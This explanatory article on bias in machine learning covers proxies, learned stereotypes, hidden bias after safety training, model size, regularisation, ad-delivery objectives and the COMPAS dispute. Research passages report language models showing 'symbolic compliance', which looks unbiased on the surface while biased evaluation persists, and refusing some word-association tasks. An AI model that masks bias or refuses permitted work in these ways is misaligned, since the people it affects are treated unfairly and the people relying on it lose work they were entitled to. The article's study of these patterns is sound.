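Random selection gives the clearest evidence. Elzayn and colleagues could compare labels because the IRS had audited nearly 72,000 randomly chosen taxpayers. A bank could similarly lend to a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, accepting some extra defaults to get better data. Doctors can't randomly withhold treatment to learn who would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore evaluates predictions of neurological recovery separately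 for patients with known outcomes and for uncertain cases, where it relies on experts' estimates.

### Removing the sensitive attribute

Neither the health-risk score nor the IRS used race, yet both produced large racial gaps. The spending example shows when deleting an attribute works. Suppose the hospital's model is given diagnoses that reveal each patient's need, but not their group or past spending. Its best prediction is the average spending at each level of need, which is 0.85 times the need when the groups are the same size. It then admits patients with a need of 9 or 10 from both groups, and the gap disappears. If the model is also given last year's spending, it can infer each patient's access to care and again predict less spending for group B.

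Isley and colleagues tested how thoroughly gender can be hidden, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme. They treated the admissions officers' scores as correct, then biased them by adding points for men and subtracting points for women. Their model received each application as embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text). When the shift averaged 2.5 points each way, on a scale from 4 to 20, almost no women remained in the model's top 20%, although gender was not an explicit input.

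A classifier could still infer gender from the embeddings. Given one man and one woman, it could tell which was which 99.6% of the time. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues, it was right 81.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that biased labels do more harm when other features strongly predict the sensitive attribute. On two datasets where those features predicted the attribute only weakly, even the most heavily biased labels made no significant difference to the study's measure of fairness.

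One remedy is to give the model fewer features. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that a feature can improve predictions of the recorded label while worsening predictions of the real target. If two people have the same number of arrests, the one from the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to a model that predicts arrests would therefore make it worse at predicting crime.

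They also reanalysed a synthetic version of the health-risk data, keeping future cost as the label but removing demographics and past costs from the inputs. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients with at least three chronic conditions, and it selected more Black patients.

Isley and colleagues instead chose the features they wanted to keep. They worked with admissions staff to define 396 relevant measures, such as coursework and work experience, and had a language model score each application on them. Models using these scores showed almost no gender bias when the researchers swapped gender cues in an application. The method does not protect against labels that overvalue a legitimate feature. When the researchers biased the scores towards economics, business and engineering graduates, the quality of the selected class fell.

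Critics of removing the sensitive attribute argue that a model may need it to correct the error. In the spending example, dividing group B's spending by 0.7 recovers the group's need exactly, but the hospital can do this only if it knows who belongs to group B. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* (2025) tests a correction of this kind, adjusting payment formulas so that payments for minority groups match fair spending targets.

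Adding group membership to a model that still predicts spending would help it reproduce the shortfall, whereas the correction changes the target. But the correction relies on a group average, so dividing by 0.7 overstates the need of any patients in B who have full access to care, and it does nothing for patients in A who have poor access. Measuring need directly, where possible, avoids both errors.

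## Stereotypes learned from text and images

Pretraining a language model needs no human assessors because the next word of the text serves as the label. The model therefore learns to predict whatever writers tend to say about a group of people.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 sentences that begin "The nurse said that". The next word is "she" in 900 of them and "he" in 100, and nothing earlier in the text reveals the nurse's sex. The model gives "she" probability *p* and "he" probability 1 − *p*. The training penalty for each sentence is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next, so the average penalty is −0.9 ln *p* − 0.1 ln(1 − *p*).

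| Probability given to "she" | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.47 |

The penalty is lowest when the model gives "she" a probability of 90%, matching its share in the text. Training thus pushes the model to copy the association and penalises it for ignoring or exaggerating the pattern. How often the model writes "she" also depends on decoding, the rule for picking a word from these probabilities.

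How often something appears in text can differ from how often it occurs in the world. If 80% of nurses are women but novelists almost always portray nurses as women, a model trained on novels learns that almost all nurses are women.

A language model that has learned to associate "nurse" with women stores that association in numbers it reuses wherever the word appears, so it may favour women's names in a new story about a nurse. The association has most influence when the text leaves the person's sex open, and a phrase such as "my brother, a nurse" usually overrides it. Models trained on captioned photographs can similarly link the word to the faces that usually appear with it.

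Researchers first measured stereotyped associations in word embeddings, which give each word a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. *Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?*, a 2016 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues, takes its title from an analogy that embeddings completed. According to *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025), Caliskan and colleagues tested embeddings in 2017 for ten associations that psychologists had found in people. Most came from the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort words when, for example, women's names share a response key with family words or with career words.

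The embeddings reproduced the human pattern of linking flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones, as well as European American names with pleasant words and African American names with unpleasant ones. Embeddings learn only from text, so these associations must have come from the text. The same inference is not safe for current language models, because they go through further training.

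### Women's ages in online media

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) studies a stereotype that can be checked against facts, the association of women with youth. In the US census, working women and men do not differ systematically in age. The researchers examined nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. For Google, they searched for pictures of 3,495 occupations and social roles, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and three people judged the age and sex of each face. Women appeared younger than men.

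The judges might have shared the stereotype, so the researchers also used photographs of celebrities whose ages were known. The women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. Those pictures may reflect whom the film industry hires, so the comparison with the census is more informative. In the service and production industries, women were older than men in every census year examined, yet Google's images showed the men as older. This comparison covers whole industries because the census figures do not give age by sex for single occupations.

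The same association appeared in text. In GPT-2 Large, an earlier OpenAI model, occupations and roles more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older age, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed similar patterns.

The researchers then had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. They gave it male and female names matched for popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. When ChatGPT scored résumés from 1 to 100, older applicants scored higher, and each extra year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's. Over twenty years that adds up to 0.8 points, which would matter mainly when an employer ranks many similar applicants. Young women scored higher than young men.

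Online media and models trained on online text show the same slant, so the training data is a likely cause. But Guilbeault and colleagues did not retrain a model on different text, and they leave the causes to future research. They describe ChatGPT as amplifying the bias. In the strict sense, that would mean the gap is larger in ChatGPT's output than in its training text, and they did not measure the gap in the training text. Their evidence does show that the models' output differs from the census.

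### Stories in ten languages

In *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), the AI-testing company Giskard searched for stereotypes without choosing them in advance. It asked 23 models for short stories about a character with one specified trait, such as a religion or an income level. It combined 79 traits with 36 situations, such as a job interview, to get 2,844 stories per model in each of ten languages, or about 650,000 in all. Three language models then extracted the character's other traits from each story.

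The researchers looked for pairs of traits that occurred together unusually often. Their measure, called lift, is the share of characters with trait A who also have trait B, divided by the share of all characters who have B. If 5% of all characters work in finance but 15% of Jewish characters do, the lift is 3. The researchers kept the 1,580 pairs that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2. A panel of 247 people in Britain then rated whether each pair reinforced a harmful stereotype, and the researchers counted a pair as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

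Each of the 23 models produced 20 to 45 harmful associations and about 200 benign ones, such as older people being retired. All of them linked non-binary people with the arts, 12 linked Jewish people with finance, and 3 linked women with administrative jobs. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

About half of each model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages. English stories tended to depict Latin American immigrants as less educated, while a link between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages associated with developing countries. A developer who tests a model only in English will therefore miss many of its stereotypes.

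Le Jeune and colleagues think the models probably inherited the shared stereotypes from similar pretraining data and similar later training, but they observed only the models' outputs. Lift compares a model's stories with one another, so it can't show whether a model exaggerates a real difference between groups. The British panel, which was 90% white, may have missed stereotypes familiar to Hindi or Arabic speakers, which would make the counts too low. Giskard, a testing company, has a commercial interest in finding faults, but it released its stories and code for others to check.

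### Dialect and accent

Models can also attach stereotypes to the way people write. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University wrote 260 groups of sentences, each expressing the same meaning in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, assessed the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates. The researchers measured how strongly each model associated the writing with words such as "reliable" and "shady". Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you* (2026) reports that models associated different dialects with different stereotypes.

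Earlier work compared only the two American varieties, so it could not separate a reaction to race from a reaction to a dialect's low prestige. The two Nigerian varieties help because they differ in prestige but both suggest a Nigerian writer. Orji argues that only dialect can explain differences in how models judge sentences with the same meaning. Matching the meaning rules out content as a cause, but a model might also react to unfamiliar spellings, whoever uses them. The experiment measures the models' judgements but does not trace them to particular training text.

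Accents can have a similar effect on models that answer spoken questions. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), a language model compared the answers that speech models gave to speakers with different accents. Answers to speakers with Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of their comparisons, the lowest rate of any accent. The answers differed in how helpful their advice was, but they were polite to all speakers, and 88% of the comparisons for respectfulness were ties.

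The evidence on accents is mixed. A second method, in which the judge picked the best and worst answers from a group, found no accent significantly different from mainstream American English. The gap in helpfulness between accents was about four times as large in one speech model as in another. A model may give worse advice because it mishears an accent that was rare in its training recordings. More recordings could fix the mishearing, but they might not remove a stereotype about the speaker.

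### Open and hidden bias

After pretraining, developers train models to avoid discriminatory answers. This safety training could weaken a model's stereotyped associations, or only teach it not to express them when a question is obviously about prejudice. Researchers therefore distinguish open bias, which appears when they ask directly, from hidden bias, which appears in tasks that do not mention prejudice or ask for an opinion.

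Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested GPT-4 for both open and hidden bias. A standard test of open bias included questions that could be answered only by relying on a stereotype. GPT-4 correctly replied to these that it lacked information 98% of the time. In the test of hidden bias, it had to write one of two group labels next to each word in a list. It put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones.

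The score on the hidden test is the sum of the shares of stereotypical pairings in each half of the list, minus 1. Zero means no association, and the pairings above score the maximum, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In another example, GPT-4 assigned five of seven science subjects to boys and five of seven humanities subjects to girls, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found stereotypical associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes they tested.

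Because the test forces a choice, a model that leans only slightly towards one label may still write it every time. Bai and colleagues therefore also tested decisions. In one task, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop. The models showed weaker biases in decisions than in word associations, and they favoured gay candidates in the decisions about sexual orientation.

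Lee and Lai looked for hidden bias in the amount of reasoning a model does. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps in tokens, short pieces of text. Lee and Lai told five such models to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the reverse, and counted the tokens they used. OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the instruction went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1 and two open-weight models also generally used more.

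The extra tokens do not show that a model would treat anyone unfairly. All five models also used more tokens to pair flowers with unpleasant words, so the test may partly measure how hard it is to follow any unusual instruction. Lee and Lai observed how the models processed the task but did not trace the associations to training data.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on most of the race and gender tests, using more tokens for the stereotypical pairings. It also refused 21% of the tasks, and 84% of those refusals were for pairings that matched the usual association. For o3-mini, 85% of refusals were for pairings that went against the usual association. Lee and Lai suggest that differences in safety training explain the contrast, but they did not vary that training.

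### What safety training changes

The best way to find out whether safety training removes stereotypes is to test the same model before and after it. Bai and colleagues tested models that had already had safety training, so their results show only the stereotypes that remained. Yahia and colleagues came closer to a before-and-after comparison by examining saved copies of small models. They found that the stages after pretraining changed the models' preference for stereotypes little, which suggests that later training can leave learned associations largely intact.

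In *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out*, Yale researchers Botelho and Wang tested how this might affect business decisions by having GPT evaluate startup pitches that differed only in the founder's name. In the first experiment, they randomly assigned 2,000 proposals names that suggested a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *AI評估表面公正實則不公平 研究揭露大型語言模型潛藏偏見*. GPT gave slightly higher scores to the women and the Black men than to the white men and ranked them last less often, but it was no more likely to choose them as winners.

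Average scores can rise without affecting who wins. Suppose a founder's three proposals score 40, 60 and 80, and a proposal needs 85 to win. Raising the lowest score to 55 lifts the average from 60 to 65, but the founder still wins nothing. Botelho and Wang call this pattern symbolic compliance, meaning that the model avoids visible discrimination without changing how it evaluates proposals.

The first experiment is weak evidence of hidden bias against women and Black founders. When names are assigned at random, a fair evaluator would give every group the same chance of winning, so the fact that these founders did not win more often is no sign of unfairness. The evaluator did treat the groups unequally by placing these founders last less often, which favoured them.

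The second experiment gives stronger support. GPT saw a simulated human evaluation along with each pitch and gave a second opinion. It corrected the human's score more readily when the evaluation openly relied on a stereotype about the founder than when the same bias was presented as a business criticism, though its corrections were limited in size. Some caution about overruling a plausible business criticism is reasonable, since a single evaluation may not reveal its bias. But people who discriminate rarely say so, and a model that corrects only open prejudice would miss much discrimination. The experiments varied names and comments, not the model's training, so the link to safety training is an interpretation.

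Other evidence suggests that hidden bias can be reduced. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the word-association test with and without reasoning, and reports that reasoning reduced bias in some cases. In the StereoTales experiment, telling models to avoid stereotypes reduced harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters did not. Reasoning does not always prevent stereotyping, however. When Sorich and colleagues (2026) had the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 patient descriptions, the models often reproduced racial and gender stereotypes about common illnesses.

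Later training may also overcorrect for stereotypes. Rozado (2026), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, describes a study in which models choosing between two résumés with matched qualifications more often picked the one with a woman's name, across a range of professions. Their ratings were more equal when they scored each résumé separately, so the forced choice may have magnified a slight preference. Knowledge at Wharton's *how to detect bias in large language models* reports that researchers who ran a separate hiring audit also warn that post-training may overcorrect for bias.

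Safety training has reduced open bias much more reliably than hidden bias, but these results do not show that it only hides stereotypes. It may also have created some preferences in the opposite direction. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that models can form new stereotypes about invented groups during a task, so not every stereotype in a model's output comes from its training text. Developers therefore need to test the decisions a model will make, in the languages and formats its users will use.

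### Whether a model should mirror the world

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether common stereotypes are accurate. According to Guilbeault and colleagues, some argue that stereotypes would not spread so widely unless they reflected something observable, while others argue that they are often exaggerated or illusory. The findings of Guilbeault and colleagues support the second view for women's ages. Other associations are accurate, and whether a model should reproduce those too is a harder question, on which people also disagree.

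The best argument for mirroring actual frequencies is that people need an accurate picture of the world. If 90% of nurses are women, a model that depicts as many male nurses as female ones misrepresents the profession and hides an imbalance that people may want to discuss. A developer could produce such a model by adding a copy of every training sentence with the pronouns swapped, which would lower the best estimate of the probability of "she" in sentences about nurses from 90% to 50%. The public can also check a model against actual frequencies. Guilbeault and colleagues needed census data to show that online images distort women's ages.

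The best argument against mirroring is that a fact about a group can be a poor guide to one of its members. Turkish has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a program translating a Turkish sentence about a nurse into English may have to guess. If 90% of nurses are women, a program that always writes "she" will get the other 10% wrong. If it mirrors the workforce by choosing "she" at random 90% of the time, it will get 10% of the women and 90% of the men wrong, or 18% of nurses overall. Mirroring is then less accurate, and both methods get most or all of the men wrong. The program could avoid the error by offering both translations.

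Pictures of a group can also change what people believe about it. Guilbeault and colleagues asked 459 Americans to search Google, some of them for images of people in various occupations. Those who picked an image of a woman estimated the average age in that occupation to be 5.5 years lower than those who picked an image of a man did. If such beliefs influence whom employers hire, even accurate pictures of today's workforce could help preserve its imbalances.

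Mirroring is therefore easiest to justify when someone asks about nurses in general, and hardest when a model is dealing with a particular nurse. Fiction and illustration are harder to judge because, although one invented nurse can't be inaccurate, thousands of them create an impression of who nurses are. Developers have to decide whether that impression should match the present workforce.

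## Choices made in training: one model for all, model size and regularisation

Many AI researchers hold that bias comes from data alone. According to Stinson, they often dismiss talk of biased algorithms as a category mistake because they regard algorithms as mathematics and mathematics as neutral. Researchers can test this claim by changing how a model is trained while keeping the data fixed, then checking whether the gap between groups changes.

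Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, ran such an experiment with a standard collection of small photographs. Each task combined an easy group of pictures, such as flowers and aquatic mammals, with a harder group, such as medium-sized mammals and carnivores. The network had to tell the two kinds apart within each group. The groups were equally large and had the same mix of correct answers. Bell and Sagun measured the accuracy gap between the groups when one network learned both, and again when a separate network learned each group. Training one network on both groups widened the gap for ResNet-18, a widely used image network, to about 1.19 times (±0.12) the gap with separate networks. For LeNet, an older and simpler network, it narrowed the gap to 0.84 times.

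The data explanation is partly right that some pictures are harder, since the same pairs tended to be hard for the different models Bell and Sagun tested. But the overlap was only partial, and no simple measure of the pictures predicted which pairs would be hard for a model. A model's inductive bias, the assumptions built into it, can also suit one group's data better than another's. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) gives the example of convolutional networks, which are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. LeNet's narrower gap is not a reason to prefer it, because the simpler models had poor average accuracy and may have been too weak to do well on either group.

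Bell and Sagun found the same effect with faces. They trained ResNet-18 to guess people's ages from equal numbers of photographs in each racial category, with matching ages. The model did worst on faces that annotators had labelled Black, and all but one of the gaps between this group and the others were wider than they would have been with a separate model for each group. Adding photographs until this group was about 1.6 times as large as each of the others narrowed the gaps, but someone who had only checked the dataset for balance would have had no reason to unbalance it.

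Like Group DRO, this remedy needs group labels. *Bias in the Machine?* summarises Hooker's argument that developers must also know in advance which attributes lead to harm, and that they should examine the model's design as well as the data.

### When a shared model widens a gap

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, worked out mathematically when a shared model widens a gap. They studied ridge regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. Training finds the weights that minimise the average squared error plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. A larger λ keeps the weights closer to zero. The penalty is a form of regularisation, a general term for measures that stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

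Let *R*₁(*f*) and *R*₂(*f*) be the mean squared errors of a model *f* on groups 1 and 2, measured against the true values without noise. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be models trained on one group each, and *f* a model trained on both. The theory averages each error over many possible training samples and defines three quantities:

- expected gap = |*R*₂(*f*₂) − *R*₁(*f*₁)|
- observed gap = |*R*₂(*f*) − *R*₁(*f*)|
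- amplification ratio = observed gap / expected gap

A ratio above 1 counts as bias amplification. The baseline here is the gap between separate models, whereas the earlier lending example compared a model's decisions with its records.

A shared model can amplify bias even when the groups are the same size. Suppose the right prediction is 2*x* for group A and *x* for group B, and the feature *x* has a variance of 4 in A and 1 in B. With plenty of data, separate models fit both groups perfectly, so the expected gap is zero. A shared model has to use one weight for both groups, and the weight with the lowest average error is (4 × 2 + 1 × 1)/5 = 1.8. Its mean squared error is 4 × 0.2² = 0.16 on A and 1 × 0.8² = 0.64 on B. The shared weight is closer to A's because the same error in the weight produces four times as much squared error in A as in B.

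Label noise (random error in the recorded labels) also affects the ratio. Subramonian and colleagues derive a simple formula for the case where the groups are the same size, there is almost no penalty, and features vary far more in group 2 than in group 1. The ratio is then approximately *c*/|*c* − 1|, where *c* is the noise variance in group 2 divided by that in group 1. The table uses their formulas with a noise variance of 1 in group 1 and four records for every feature.

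| Noise variance in group 2 | Errors of separate models (groups 1, 2) | Expected gap | Errors of shared model (groups 1, 2) | Observed gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | infinite |
| 3 | 1, 3 | 2 | 0, 3 | 3 | 1.5 |

Sharing a model harms neither group in this table. Group 2's error is the same either way, while group 1's falls to zero because group 2's records determine the shared weights. The ratio exceeds 1 in the last two rows only because group 1 gains, and it is infinite in the middle row because the expected gap is zero. A developer who looked only at the ratio, and not at the errors, could mistake this for the first example, in which group B loses from sharing.

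Training one model for all groups can also narrow a gap between them. Subramonian and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits red or green at random, then gave wrong labels to 5% of the red training images and 25% of the green ones. A network trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red. A single network trained on both did about equally well on the two colours, because the red digits provided cleaner examples of the same shapes.

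Separate models therefore do not always help. Each one learns from fewer records, and whoever uses them must know a person's group to choose the right one. They are most promising when the same input means different things in different groups and each group has plenty of data.

### Model size and the penalty

To study model size, Subramonian and colleagues varied the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) separately from the number of features. With few parameters, the amplification ratio is close to 1. When there are more features than training records, the ratio peaks where the number of parameters equals the number of records. A model of that size has just enough parameters to fit every label, including the noise, and its predictions are erratic. Larger models still amplify the gap when there are more features than records, most of all when the two numbers are about equal.

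When there are fewer features than records, the observed gap shrinks as the model grows but levels off above zero. Subramonian and colleagues examined one such case in which the majority made up 90% of the data and some features varied only in the minority, so the majority's records contained no information about the weights of those features. In some of these settings, the minority's error stayed higher however large the model became.

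The penalty's effect depends on the model's size. A heavy penalty keeps the ratio near 1. As the penalty weakens, models with more parameters than records widen the gap more and more, while smaller models narrow it. When a model has about as many parameters as records, the gap first narrows and then widens, so an intermediate penalty works best. In this theory, training for longer has roughly the same effect as weakening the penalty, so stopping early can also reduce amplification. Subramonian and colleagues recommend weighing the ratio against overall error, since a heavy penalty can make predictions worse for everyone.

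The theory covers only linear models and assumes that the data roughly follow a normal distribution. Bell and Sagun's experiments with ResNet-18 did not fit it well. The amplification ratio peaked at about 1.2 early in training and then fell to just above 1, so stopping early would have increased amplification. An ordinary penalty on the weights had almost no effect, and widening the network brought the ratio close to 1. Penalising how sharply the output changes with the input reduced it below 1. Developers can use the theory to decide which settings to try, but they have to test a real network to find the best one.

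Regularisation can also hurt small groups directly. Suppose a model starts from the overall average and learns a correction for each group by minimising the total squared error plus λ times the squared correction. A group with *n* records then gets only *n*/(*n* + λ) of the correction it needs. With λ = 50, a group with 950 records gets 95% of its correction and a group with 50 records gets half. *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning* (2020) and *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning* (2021) describe a similar effect on rare outcomes, which a heavily regularised model tends to predict less often than they occur.

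### Misleading cues and memorised exceptions

Some features predict the label for most records but fail for a minority. In Waterbirds, a test set researchers built to study this problem, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. A model can do well on average by relying on the background, but it will then misclassify a duck in a field.

Suppose 950 of 1,000 training photographs show a bird against its usual background and 50 show one against an unusual background. The bird's shape gives the right answer except in 100 blurred photographs, 5 of which have unusual backgrounds. A small model that can learn only one rule will learn to use the background, which gets 50 photographs wrong instead of 100. If the data is reweighted so that each photograph with an unusual background counts 19 times, the background rule has a weighted error of 50 × 19 = 950 and the shape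 rule has one of 95 + 5 × 19 = 190, so the model learns to use shape instead.

A large model can memorise the photographs that its rule gets wrong. Its training error is then zero with either rule, so the weights no longer affect which rule it learns. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) argues that large models tend towards the solution that requires less memorising. Here that solution is to use the background, which leaves 50 photographs to memorise instead of 100. Memorising those 50 does not help the model classify new photographs of ducks in fields.

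In one experiment, researchers trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, among whom blond men are rare. They used reweighting, which makes examples from rare groups count for more in training. The smallest network had an error rate of 25.6% on its worst group. Networks large enough to fit every training label were more accurate on average, but their worst-group error rates were above 60%. Discarding most of the examples from the majority groups worked better than reweighting. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well, both on average and on the worst group, as a small model trained on all of it.

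These results do not show that larger models always do worse on minorities. Sagawa and colleagues found that without reweighting, models of every size did badly on the worst group. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021) also studied training without reweighting, using both images and text, in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*. Larger models did no worse on the worst group, and on two datasets they did better if they had already been trained on other data. Pretraining may help because the model has already learned useful features, such as the shapes of birds.

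### Tests of larger models

Today's models are far larger, and nearly all of them are pretrained. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (July 2026), Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos tested 194 models of up to 3.6 billion parameters that match pictures to captions. In one test, UrbanCars, the models classify a car as a city or country type when the background and a nearby object, such as a cow, may both point to the wrong answer.

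In comparisons where only model size varied, the larger model was on average 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet but 4.2 points less accurate on the worst group in UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results varied widely, with the larger model doing better in 12 comparisons and the smaller one in 13. ImageNet accuracy was also a poor predictor of accuracy on the worst group. Two models that both scored about 83% on ImageNet scored 86.4% and 31.2% on the worst group in UrbanCars.

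The training data mattered more than model size. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7% on the worst group in UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. Some of that difference may come from the models, but among models of the same design, those trained on larger and better-filtered datasets also tended to do better. This supports the weaker claim that data is often the most important cause but not the only one.

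Other tests of image models gave conflicting results on size. *From What to How* (2025) found that larger versions of CLIP, a well-known model of the same kind, were consistently better at resisting misleading cues. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) used 124 misleading cues to test 15 models that answer questions about pictures, and found that even the best often relied on the cues. Further training on artificial examples helped the models resist cues they had not seen before but reduced their overall performance.

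The evidence on language models is just as mixed. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that larger models in a family mostly had wider gaps between groups when asked to compare them. The paper suggests that larger models memorise more stereotypes and that their reasoning often justifies a biased choice instead of correcting it. But *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), which tested 18 models on assessing call-centre staff, found that larger models were generally fairer. *LLMs on Trial* (2025) found no reliable link between size and fairness in judicial tasks.

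The type of task may explain some of this disagreement. *HALF* (2025) compared Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. On low-stakes tasks such as open-ended writing, the fairness score rose with size, from 41.0% to 55.0%. On medical, legal and mental-health tasks, it stayed near 46%. On a middle group that included translation and recommendations, it rose to 46.3% and then dropped to 26.7%. Models released in different sizes can also differ in their data and later training, so these tests isolate size less well than the matched comparisons of image models.

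A developer therefore can't assume that a larger model will be fairer or less fair. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found no consistent effect of size across seven datasets, and advises developers with limited resources to pick a moderate size and focus on tuning the training procedure.

### Choosing what to optimise

The choices discussed so far affect how well a model achieves its objective, but the objective itself can also produce a gap. Suppose a website can show an advertisement for a mechanic's job 1,000 times, and 3% of men and 2% of women who see it will click. Splitting the views equally between men and women brings 25 clicks, while showing the advertisement only to men brings 30. A system that maximises clicks and knows only each user's sex will therefore show it only to men, although women would make up two fifths of those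 who clicked under an equal split. This can happen even if the click records are accurate, because the objective doesn't include women's chance to hear about the job.

Maximising average satisfaction can have a similar effect. If 70% of users like short answers and 30% like long ones, a system that has to treat everyone alike will give everyone short answers. Training a language model against a reward model raises the same problem in a more complicated form.

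In 2022 and 2023, the campaign group Global Witness paid to show real job vacancies on Facebook in several countries. Berty Bannor, a lawyer for a Dutch women's rights group that brought a complaint, says in Anadolu Ajansı's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* that the advertisements' pictures and wording were gender-neutral. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, 90.9% of the advertisements for typically male jobs, such as mechanic, reached men, and 78.6% of those for typically female jobs, such as preschool teacher, reached women.

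Meta, which owns Facebook, said that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. But Facebook's algorithm determines which users see each advertisement, and it learns from their clicks. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that the way the algorithm showed job advertisements was indirect sex discrimination, and said Meta should have monitored and adjusted it (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). France's rights watchdog reached a similar conclusion in October 2025, and Meta rejected its ruling (Reuters, 2025, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*).

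Global Witness could see who received the advertisements but not how the algorithm chose the recipients, so its figures can't show how much of the gap came from maximising clicks. The Dutch institute did not need to settle that question, because the figures created a presumption of discrimination that Meta failed to rebut.

The gap comes from the objective, so more click data would not close it. The website in the example could instead show the job advertisement to men and women equally often, but it would then lose 5 of its 30 clicks.

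## Choices made around the trained model: thresholds, decoding, compression

A trained model produces numbers, such as a risk score for a defendant or a probability for each possible next word. People decide how to turn those numbers into decisions or text, how to reduce the computing power the model needs, and how many organisations will rely on it. These choices can widen a gap between groups without changing what the model has learned.

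### Thresholds and the COMPAS dispute

A court that uses a risk score needs a threshold above which a defendant counts as high risk. Four quantities then describe the results for a group. The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend. The true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) are here the shares of reoffenders and of non-reoffenders whom the score flags as high risk. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used an equation that links all four:

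FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The equation follows from counting people. Suppose two groups of 1,000 have different base rates, but the score has a PPV of 0.6 and a TPR of 0.7 in both.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend, and flagged | 350 | 210 |
| All flagged | 350/0.6 = 583 | 210/0.6 = 350 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 233 | 140 |
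| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the score catches the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet it wrongly flags people who don't reoffend more than twice as often in the first group as in the second. Closing that gap would open another. If the score caught 70% of reoffenders and wrongly flagged 30% of everyone else in both groups, 70% of flagged people in the first group would reoffend but only 50% in the second. All three rates can match only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the score makes no mistakes.

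The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, is a real case of this conflict. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with arrests over the next two years, and treated any score above "low" as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of new arrests | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
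| True positive rate | 72% | 52% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica was right about the false positive rates. In *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, rejected the charge of racial bias. It was right that a flag meant about the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. Chouldechova showed that when base rates differ this much, equal predictive values make some difference in error rates unavoidable.

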